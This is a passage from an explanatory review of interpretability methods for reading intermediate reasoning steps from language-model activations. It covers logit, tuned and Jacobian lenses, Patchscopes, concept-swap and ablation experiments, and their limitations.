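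$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised scores} \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or just under 0.05, so the test doesn't have to be expensive.

Put together with the control tasks, the paper's recommendations suggest that a sound probing study of multi-hop questions should do the following:

- **State the claim.** "A probe can decode the bridge entity", "the network computed it" and "the network used it" need different evidence, and probing alone can't establish the last of these.
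- **Test on new material.** The test questions should describe the bridge entity in words that the training questions didn't use.
- **Control for likely shortcuts**, such as individual words, position or the final answer.
- **Compare with randomised networks** and report the improvement over them, as well as the improvement over guessing.
- **Report the uncertainty**, and correct for the number of layers and positions searched.

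### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels and no training. It treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)).$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and $\text{norm}$ is the rescaling the model applies just before it. The result is what the model's next-token prediction would be if the remaining layers added nothing.

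*J-Space* (2026), an article published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using a version of the spider prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Lower layers gave vague continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

The logit lens works poorly at earlier layers, because a direction that means "spider" at the last layer may mean something else in the middle of the network. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude a question with the unstated intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" at layers below 58% of the network's depth. They found the lens very useful at later layers.

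Unlike a probe, a logit lens can't memorise the task, because it isn't trained, but it can still mislead a reader. The Gemma display shows eight tokens at each of 16 layers, so a reader has 128 chances to spot an expected word. A fair test fixes the layers, the position and the required rank in advance, and checks that the word ranks lower when the prompt describes something else. Yang and colleagues make this kind of check when they compare "Superstition" with "Thriller".

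The tuned lens, from 2023, tries to correct the mismatch between layers. It inserts a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l h + b_l)).$$

Researchers fit $A_l$ and $b_l$ to make the output match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer because this training rewards using any clue in the activation that helps predict the output, even one the network hasn't used yet, and never rewards showing an intermediate step. On the Mars question, its top answer was "red" from 38% of the network's depth onwards, with "Mars" ranked lower at some layers.

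In the first third of the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens recovered almost no intermediate answers when the next token was a line break or a full stop, because it predicted that token instead.

This is a serious fault when studying whether models take steps internally. Someone who saw "red" at every layer from 38% upwards might conclude that the model had a shortcut to the answer, when it was the lens that had skipped the intermediate step.

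### Patchscopes

Probes and lenses return items from a list, but an activation may hold something that takes a sentence to describe. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the language model itself as the decoder. The researcher records an activation from one run, then starts a second run with a prompt designed to draw out a description, such as a few words with their definitions followed by a placeholder. The researcher replaces the activation at the placeholder with the recorded one, and the model continues the text by defining whatever the recorded activation represents.

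The output can name concepts of any length and describe how they relate. But each reading needs a separate run of the model, and the model may produce a description that has little to do with the activation.

The model can also reason during the second run. If the recorded activation only represents "an animal that spins webs", the model may work out "spider" while writing the description, and readers could wrongly attribute that step to the first run. Inserting the activation at a late layer leaves fewer layers in which this could happen at that position, but the model can still reason as it writes. Researchers have trained other models to answer questions about activations or describe them in text, but these models may also make up descriptions.

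### The Jacobian lens

Most of the spider results described so far come from the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in July 2026. It decodes an activation by its average effect on what the model might write, now or later.

Suppose that the activation at layer $l$ and position $t$ changes by a small amount $\delta$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer activation at position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. For a small enough change, the shift is approximately

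$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\,\delta.$$

The derivative here is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final activation per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the earlier one. The Jacobian depends on the prompt and on both positions. To get a single matrix for the whole layer, the researchers averaged it over all pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$ in a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each:

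$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

The lens uses this matrix in place of all the layers above $l$, and then applies the model's normalisation and unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h)).$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Computing $J_l$ takes many backward passes but is needed only once per model. Each reading after that takes one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the unembedding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took the derivative of the second-to-last layer's activations instead of the last layer's, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

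### A two-dimensional example

A hypothetical model has activations of only two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its unembedding scores "spider" by the first number, "eight" by the second, and "piano" by the negative of the first. This example omits normalisation to keep the arithmetic simple.

The middle layer represents spiders differently from the last layer, with a negative first number. While reading the web-spinning prompt, the model has the activation $h = (-1,\ 0.2)$ there. Suppose that researchers compute the Jacobian on four prompts, one about counting legs and three about other things:

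$$J_{\text{legs}} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{other}} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row is the same in both matrices. In every prompt, making the first number more negative pushes the model towards saying "spider". The bottom-left entry depends on the prompt. When the topic is leg counts, the same change also pushes the model strongly towards "eight", and in the other prompts it pushes slightly away from it. Averaging one copy of $J_{\text{legs}}$ and three of $J_{\text{other}}$ gives

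$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (2,\ 0.2).$$

The scores for "spider", "eight" and "piano" are then 2, 0.2 and −2. With $J_{\text{legs}}$ alone, $J_{\text{legs}}h = (2,\ 3.2)$ and the scores are 2, 3.2 and −2. The logit lens applies the unembedding to $h$ directly and gets −1, 0.2 and 1. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

| Method | "spider" | "eight" | "piano" |
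|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logit lens | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Jacobian from the leg-counting prompt alone | 23% | 77% | <1% |
| Averaged Jacobian | 84% | 14% | 2% |

The logit lens gives nonsense because it reads the middle layer as if it were the last. The Jacobian from a single prompt gives the final answer because, in that prompt, the model's representation of spiders mainly makes it say "eight". Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts cancels this effect and leaves the one they all share, which is to make the model more likely to say "spider".

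### How far to trust the Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate answers, measuring how often each lens ranked those answers among its top tokens. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and larger on tasks such as arithmetic and rhyming. Averaging the Jacobian over ten prompts was enough to beat both other lenses. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but a tool for finding intermediate steps doesn't need to do that well.

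*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested the lens on a much older and smaller model. One of its measures was how highly the lens ranked the correct final answer, which started around 11,000th and reached single digits only at the last layer. This is a poor test because the lens isn't meant to show the final answer. But the post also raises a fair concern that rankings partly reflect how common a token is. A constant that both lenses add to the scores correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency.

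Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain mathematically why an average of local slopes can work as a map for a whole layer. Let $f(h)$ be the average final-layer activation, now and at later positions, that follows from $h$. If activations have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

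The right-hand side is the slope from an ordinary least-squares regression of $f(h)$ on $h$. The averaged Jacobian is therefore the best linear predictor of the final layer's activations, up to a constant.

This seems to weaken the contrast with the tuned lens, which also fits a linear map to predict the model's output. The two still have different targets, since the Jacobian lens averages over many later positions while the tuned lens predicts only the next token. They also differ in method, since a derivative holds the activations at other positions fixed while a regression captures anything that varies with $h$. Yan and colleagues' derivation omits this second difference by treating the final activations as a function of $h$ alone.

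The readings contain errors because real activations aren't Gaussian and real layers aren't linear. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B both sources of error grew with distance from the final layer, which helps explain why early layers give noisy readings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a modified version that recovered more intermediate answers than the original in larger models, but not in the smallest ones.

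Averaging can also hide an intermediate result that affects the output in one way in some prompts and in the opposite way in others, because these effects can cancel out, as the push towards "eight" did in the toy example. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent" features, which are roughly directions along which a small change grows through the later layers and has a similar effect across contexts. A word's absence from the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped the step.

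The lens has only one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so a question with "photosynthesis" as its hidden intermediate gives just the fragment "phot". Taking the derivative for the whole word isn't straightforward, because the probability of its second fragment depends on the model having already written the first.

Their workaround, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before $w$ would come next, and the researchers averaged the activations at the end of those passages. The word's direction is

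$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average for that word and $\mu$ the average over all words. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance $\Sigma$ reduces the influence of directions that vary a lot for every word, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. On 126 multi-hop prompts, the template lens did about equally well whether the intermediate was one token long or four, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the words got longer. But because its directions come from contexts where the word is about to appear, the template lens sometimes skips to the final answer like the tuned lens.

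### Decoding the structure of the reasoning

A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are connected. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to recover those connections from attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. They assumed that a solution is a tree, with the useful inputs as leaves and the answer at the root.

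Their simplest task was to find the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers. Its tree has the $k$ smallest numbers as leaves and the answer as the root. They recorded how much attention the last token paid to each number at each layer, averaged over the attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part). One classifier then predicted which numbers belonged in the tree, and another predicted the level of each. Both simply looked up the most similar examples, which limited how much of the task they could learn themselves. The researchers scored each classifier against the same procedure on a randomly initialised model:

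$$S = \frac{F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}.$$

$F$ is an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy. A score of 0 means the model's attention was no more informative than the random model's, and 1 means the classifier recovered everything.

After GPT-2 was fine-tuned on the task, the scores were 77–94% for finding the right numbers and 88–98% for placing them in the tree. Before fine-tuning, when GPT-2 couldn't do the task at all, the scores were at most 26% and 21%. In the fine-tuned model, the last token attended to the $k$ smallest numbers in the lower layers and to the answer in the upper layers. LLaMA 7B also scored well above the random baseline on simple logic and science questions.

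Hou and colleagues took this as evidence that the models reason in several steps. It is good evidence that attention follows the order of the assumed tree. But the researchers supplied the tree's shape, and the trees in the number task and the logic questions had at most two levels. Attention weights also show where information comes from but not what the network does with it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) gets closer to identifying an algorithm by reverse-engineering a transformer trained only on a tree-climbing task. It identifies "deduction heads" that each move one level up the tree, so the network climbs one level per layer.

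In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) searched for complete chains of arithmetic in models built to reason without words. These models produce six activations before answering, feeding each one back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Applying the unembedding to the six activations gave 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum.

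To check for this automatically, the researchers searched backwards from the final answer for the numbers needed at each step, looking at the top ten tokens at each position. Depending on the model, they found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the model had answered correctly. They found one less often when the model's answer was wrong, as one would expect if the readings reflect the actual reasoning. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the search also required the right answer to be among the top tokens at the end.

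Both kinds of model in the study learned from written solutions. In one, activations gradually replaced the written steps during training, and in the other, the activations were trained to copy what a step-by-step model computed. Readable steps in their activations are therefore less surprising than they would be in a model trained only on answers. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed the six activations, so any reasoning trace decoded from those activations would have described steps the models didn't need.

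The search requires knowing a correct solution in advance, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tested a method that doesn't. It proposes a step that an activation might encode, such as 10 × 3 = 30, then changes the numbers in the prompt and checks whether the decoded result changes to match. Such a match is much less likely to happen by chance than finding a 30 somewhere in a list. The method confirmed a full chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

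### Decoding computation over filler tokens

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that when a model improves by counting or printing dots before it answers, its activations at those filler positions give clues about what it is computing, though the filler itself does not. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?"

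Filler changed how information reached the answer. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position normally gave 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, and the answer position instead drew on the filler, which had drawn on the question.

The researchers decoded the filler positions without training anything or telling the decoder the right answers:

1. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network.
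2. From each token's probability, they subtracted its average over all questions, which removed tokens that score highly whatever the question is.
3. They added up the results over all layers and positions and kept the top 50 tokens.
4. They gave this list to another language model, the judge, and asked which numbers or concepts the first model had been reasoning about. The judge saw neither the question nor the answer.

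The table shows how often the hidden intermediate was among the top two tokens on the list, and how often it was among the top two guesses of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For sums of two facts, both facts had to appear. The figures cover only questions the model answered correctly.

| Task and model | Top two tokens | With judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| One recalled fact plus a given number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
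| Sum of two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two recalled facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| A letter of a recalled name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| A letter of a recalled name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The judge could be doing some of the reasoning itself, just as a probe can. To test this, Brauer and colleagues replaced the two recalled numbers on the list with random ones. The judge's success at naming both original numbers fell from 82.3% to 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and from 90.0% to 28.2% for Kimi K2. The remaining successes show that the judge sometimes generates numbers that aren't on the list, so the paper's conclusion that it only selects from the list is too strong. The judge probably produced tungsten's atomic number, 74, from the word "tungsten", which did come from the activations. The figures without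 a judge are a safer guide to what the activations contain.

The equations are the clearest case because their variable names and numbers are arbitrary, giving the judge nothing to infer from. The judge added almost nothing to the 82.1% that the list achieved alone.

The tasks all have intermediates with short names, and gave the models no incentive to hide them. The method would miss anything in the activations that doesn't correspond to words in the vocabulary. On DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts, a Jacobian lens found the intermediates at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, with accuracies within 2 percentage points of each other.

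The readings also help to explain wrong answers. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum of two facts wrong, both facts were usually still readable at the filler positions, which shows that the model had recalled them and made its mistake in the addition. The correct sum was missing, but that adds little evidence because the model had answered with a different number.

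## Testing whether the decoded steps cause the answer

If a model uses "spider" to work out the number of legs, replacing "spider" with "ant" in its activations should change its answer from 8 to 6. If "spider" is only a by-product of reading the question, the model should still answer 8. Damage to the activations might also change the answer, but it would be unlikely to produce 6. A change to the specific answer researchers predicted is therefore much better evidence that the model uses the decoded step than a change they predicted only in general.

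### Earlier tests on Stevie Wonder and Dallas

Yang and colleagues ran an early causal test in February 2024, using 45,595 prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" that covered 52 types of two-hop question. Recall of the singer was stronger in about 70% of cases, and predictions were closer to those for the singer's name in about 60%. These two effects, described earlier, occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

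The two effects occurred in 70% and 60% of cases, and together in 40%. The 40% figure adds little, because unrelated effects would occur together in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases. But the rates varied widely between types of question, and for up to 23% of the types, both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases. The first hop became clearer as models grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, while the second hop barely changed.

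Yang and colleagues concluded that the evidence was substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second. In testing the second hop, they counted any shift of the predictions in the right direction, however small, even if the answer didn't change. They also suspected that models spread the process over more layers and token positions than they had examined, which would make their figures too low.

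In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used a diagram called an attribution graph to estimate how much each internal feature contributed to later features and to the answer for the Dallas prompt. To test the route through Texas, they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the route through the state must have outweighed the direct route from Dallas to Austin. But we can't infer from one prompt how often models take such a route.

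### Swapping two concepts

Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a swap that researchers can repeat on many questions. It relies on the Jacobian lens, which gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the space of activations. Let $v_s$ be the direction for "spider" at some layer and $v_a$ the direction for "ant", and let $V = [v_s\ v_a]$ be the matrix with these directions as its columns. The first step is to measure how much of each direction the activation $h$ contains:

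$$c = V^+ h.$$

$V^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. It gives the two numbers $c = (c_s, c_a)$ for which $c_s v_s + c_a v_a$ comes as close as possible to $h$. The second step exchanges these numbers, an operation written as $\sigma$, and puts the result back into the activation:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

Suppose that activations had only three numbers, with $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_a = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3.3, 0.4, 5)$. The two directions overlap, as we might expect for two small animals. If we simply took the dot product of $h$ with each direction, we would get 3.3 for "spider" and 2.3 for "ant", but most of the "ant" score would come from the overlap. The pseudoinverse corrects for this and gives $c = (3, 0.5)$. Exchanging the numbers gives $(0.5, 3)$, and so

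$$h_{\text{new}} = (3.3,\ 0.4,\ 5) + (-1,\ 2,\ 0) = (2.3,\ 2.4,\ 5).$$

The activation now contains as much "ant" as it contained "spider" before. The third number, which stands for everything else the model represents at that point, is still 5.

The researchers made this swap at every token position, across a range of middle layers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8 to the web-spinning prompt. A swap at a single layer might fail because later layers could recompute "spider" from the description.

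Swaps also worked on intermediate steps that aren't facts. When the model continued a poem after "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line, which ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" made the model end the line in "morning light", with the word before the rhyme also changed to suit the new ending.

In another example, the model was given a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to repeat the choice or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case, and swapping them reversed the model's choice in both cases. Neel Nanda, in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, found this example particularly compelling. The words appeared at a full stop in the prompt, where they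 weren't plausible next words, so there was no obvious reason for the model to represent them except to use them later.

### How often swaps work

Anthropic's researchers measured how often swaps succeed on a set of 50 two-hop questions with known intermediate answers. They picked each replacement at random from the same category as the original, and counted a swap as successful only if the model's top answer became the correct one for the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

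With only 50 questions, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 56% to 81% for the larger models and 40% to 67% for Haiku, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The questions were also easy. Sonnet 4.5 normally answered nearly all of them correctly, and every intermediate answer was a single token. The results may not carry over to harder questions, such as those in SOCRATES whose intermediate answer is a year, on which most models did badly.

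A larger experiment gives a better idea of when swaps fail. Its prompts named the starting concept, as in "the capital of France is", so it tested only the kind of lookup that a second hop requires. The researchers applied the same swap, from "France" to "China", to prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Later layers therefore seem to look up whichever fact the question asks for.

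Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for number words. Month swaps sometimes worked, but animal swaps rarely did, so the success with "spider" and "ant" isn't typical. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the number of successes to 101.

When a swap failed, the model usually gave its original answer. Failures were most common where the lens direction for the original concept was weak before the swap, which suggests that the swap often missed the representation the model was using. The model might handle small numbers without the representations that the lens picks up, or represent them in directions that don't match the lens's directions for number tokens.

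Names that span several tokens cause a similar problem. The researchers couldn't replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven by swapping the directions for "tch" and "beeth". But with the template lens, which has one direction for each whole name, they changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

The 30% failure rate for two-hop swaps on the larger models doesn't measure how often those models used a shortcut, because some failures may come from shortcuts and others from an inaccurate lens. Nanda expects inaccuracy to matter more for interventions than for readings. Removing an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept behind, and pushing harder to remove the rest also amplifies the error.

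### Ruling out a hidden copy of the answer

The swap could also succeed for the wrong reason. If the direction for "spider" contained part of the direction for "8", and "ant" part of "6", swapping the animals would also swap the answers. The model would then answer 6 without looking up how many legs an ant has.

Anthropic's researchers swapped either the intermediate answers or the final answers over different ranges of layers. If swapping the intermediate answer worked only because it also swapped the final answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate answer took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network. The researchers concluded that the model represents and uses the intermediate answer before it has computed the final one.

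This is good evidence, but it assumes that the lens finds the direction for the final answer as accurately as the one for the intermediate step. If it doesn't, swapping the answers early could fail even if the model already represents the answer. This is a particular concern for leg counts, because number words were the category where swaps never worked at normal strength.

Nanda and two collaborators repeated the comparison on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and got a different result. Swapping the intermediate had some effect on two-hop questions, but swapping the final answer always had a larger one. Nanda's review suggests that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations may be closely related. The team reproduced Anthropic's results on multilingual prompts, but not on poetry or arithmetic, possibly because their replication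 had mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. So far, the evidence that intermediates come before answers in two-hop recall comes mainly from Anthropic's experiments with its own models.

### Which part of the representation the model uses

All these swaps used directions from the lens. Anthropic's researchers also tested whether those directions matter more than the rest of the model's representation of a concept. For 90 two-hop questions, they used the probes described earlier, which come from averaged activations and don't depend on the lens.

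They then split each probe in two. The verbalisable part was the best approximation to the probe using 25 lens directions, none with a negative weight. It accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, and the remainder made up the rest. They repeated the swaps with each part:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---:|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
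| Verbalisable part of the probes | 61% |
| Remainder of the probes | 28% |
| Remainder, with the verbalisable part held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows a test of whether the remainder acts through the verbalisable part. Changing only the remainder from China to France might cause later layers to rewrite the verbalisable part to match. To prevent this, the researchers held the verbalisable part at its values from the unmodified run, and the success rate fell from 28% to 6%. Most of the remainder's influence therefore seems to pass through the verbalisable part.

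This last test may have been unfair, because the part held fixed still represented the country as China. The 61% and 28% results are a fairer comparison, because in both tests the researchers changed one part and left the other free to adjust in later layers. Swapping the verbalisable part worked about twice as often as swapping the other part, even though it accounts for much less of the variance.

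This supports using a lens to look for intermediate answers in two-hop questions. It also means how much information the activations contain about a concept is a poor guide to how much the model uses it, since a probe trained for accuracy might rely mostly on the remainder.

### Removing the intermediate concepts

Swaps test one concept at a time. To find out which tasks depend on such concepts, Anthropic's researchers removed, or ablated, the ten most active lens directions at every token position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for any token among the model's ten most likely next words, to disrupt its reasoning without directly blocking the answer. The strength of the ablation depended on how many layers it covered.

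Under the heaviest ablation, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model also did much worse on several other tasks, falling below an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions.

Five tasks were almost unaffected:

- answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark
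- finding the odd one out
- copying an answer from a passage
- judging whether a text is positive or negative
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

The researchers say the tasks the model could still do can be solved by shallow classification, comparison or recall. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) see a parallel with the division between conscious and unconscious processing in people. But the number of steps a task requires doesn't fully explain the results. Accuracy fell sharply on trivia questions, many of which require only a single fact, yet the model could still answer multiple-choice questions that also test knowledge. Perhaps the model needs the verbalisable concepts more when it has to produce an answer than when it can choose from a list. Anthropic's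 researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will depend on these concepts.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers' explanation is that the model can read intermediate results it has written down, so it no longer has to hold them internally.

Some of the difference between writing out steps and answering directly may also come from the design of the ablation, which spares the model's most likely next words. The ablation leaves "42" in place when the model is about to write it as an intermediate result, but can remove it when the model has to answer directly, because "42" never becomes a likely next word. The comparison still suggests that written steps reduce the need for internal ones.

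Removing a concept can also have different effects at different depths. In one experiment, the model read a sentence that hinted at France through croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the middle layers hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing "France" from later layers made the model less likely to say it in either case. Removing a concept at one depth can therefore miss uses of it at other depths, or uses that only show up with a different question.

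### Activations outside the normal range

Interventions can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use. The model's response might then reveal more about how it handles unusual activations than about how it normally answers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this problem in three common methods:

- adding the average difference between two groups of activations
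- editing activations with sparse autoencoders, which break them into learned features
- distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to swap.

The paper measured the problem using the earth mover's distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural ones than separate samples of natural ones were from each other. This happened even when the model's behaviour was highly accurate, so getting the predicted answer doesn't prove that an intervention kept the activations normal.

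The paper predates the Jacobian lens, but the same concern applies to the swaps. An ordinary swap reuses amounts that were already present. In the worked example, "spider" and "ant" went from 3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 3, but doubling the strength would give −2 and 5.5, which may be well outside the normal range. Even an ordinary swap creates an odd mixture, in which the part of the activation the lens can read represents "ant" while most of the activation still reflects a spider.

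An unnatural activation is unlikely to produce the right answer for an ant by accident. The harder problem is that the swap might activate a route the model has but doesn't normally use for this question. Suppose the model answers the question from a memorised link between web-spinning and the number eight, but can also look up the number of legs for whichever animal is most strongly represented in its activations. A strong "ant" signal could trigger that lookup and override the memorised link. The swap would then succeed even though the model normally answers the question by a shortcut.

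The ablation results count against this explanation. Removing the verbalisable concepts reduced the model's two-hop accuracy to almost nothing, which shouldn't have happened if the model relied on shortcuts that bypass those concepts. But this evidence isn't decisive either. Accuracy on trivia questions also dropped, which suggests that the ablation disrupts the recall of single facts, and it might have disrupted memorised shortcuts in the same way.

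### When readable steps make no difference

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (June 2026) warn more generally against treating readable steps as explanations in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They studied latent reasoning models, which, like those that Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded, feed their activations back in as input. One design, Coconut, gradually replaces written steps with activations during training, and the other, CODI, learns to compress a written solution into activations. In the main experiments, they trained small GPT-2 models separately on puzzles about following links through a graph and on school arithmetic.

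One control followed Coconut's training schedule but used learned placeholder tokens in place of the activations that Coconut feeds back into the model. If a readable pattern comes from the feedback, it should be missing from this control. Earlier researchers had found signs that Coconut explores several branches of a graph at once and gradually settles on the right one, but the control showed the same signs. On arithmetic, correct intermediate results were readable in the control more often than in CODI.

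They then removed the activations or placeholder tokens that the models normally work through before answering:

| Model | Graph puzzles, normal | Graph puzzles, removed | Arithmetic, normal | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's apparent search through the graph made almost no difference to its accuracy, but its arithmetic depended heavily on the extra steps. One variant, trained on a disrupted schedule, scored 30.8% on arithmetic with the extra steps and 39.1% without them.

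A model that doesn't need a step may still use it when it is available, because another part of the network can take over once the step is gone. To look for such use, Aswal and colleagues turned to patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. They ran the model on one problem, then on a second problem with a different answer, and inserted an activation from the first run into the second. They measured how far this restored the model's original predictions:

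$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{unpatched}}}.$$

$D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much the predictions in the second run differ from those in the first. A recovery of 1 means the inserted activation fully restored the original predictions, and 0 means it had no effect. On the graph puzzles, patching the prompt gave a large recovery, but patching the fed-back activations gave none. On arithmetic, patching all the fed-back activations together gave the strongest recovery for Coconut and CODI, even though the prompt belonged to the other problem.

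The researchers also amplified selected directions in the fed-back activations by up to 100 times. On the graph puzzles, this could change the answers of Coconut and the control far more often than amplifying random directions did, even though neither model needed the extra steps. The researchers concluded that a model's use of a step is a matter of degree. On arithmetic, however, amplifying random directions changed answers about as often as amplifying the selected ones, so a changed answer at such strengths may only mean that the intervention disrupted the model.

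These results don't contradict the swap experiments. The models were small, had learned from written solutions and used a feedback mechanism that ordinary language models lack. The paper also mainly criticizes researchers who infer a mechanism from readable patterns alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers changed the decoded concepts and predicted the new answers. But ordinary models may have backup routes too, as in the Dallas example. So a model that still answers correctly after researchers remove "Texas" may have used it before.

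## The order in which the steps are computed across layers

The simplest account of internal decomposition is that a network works through a question from bottom to top. Early layers find the spider, later layers look up its legs, and a question with more hops needs more layers. Liu and colleagues call this the hop-aligned view and write it as

$$e_{i+1} = F_i(e_i, r_i),$$

where a separate group of layers carries out each $F_i$, taking the previous group's result $e_i$ as its input. If a network has $L$ layers and each hop takes about $c$ of them, it can complete at most $L/c$ hops before it has to answer.

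On this view, intermediate results should become readable one after another at increasing depth. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a clear case. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the Jacobian lens readout about 71% of the way up the network, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer.

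The order is less clear-cut than it looks from these figures. The researchers read 25 evenly spaced layers, and 21 and 42 appeared only two readings apart. All three numbers started rising in the ranking together, soon after the first third of the network, and separated only around 71% of the way through. The model may have been working on all three at once and settling them in order.

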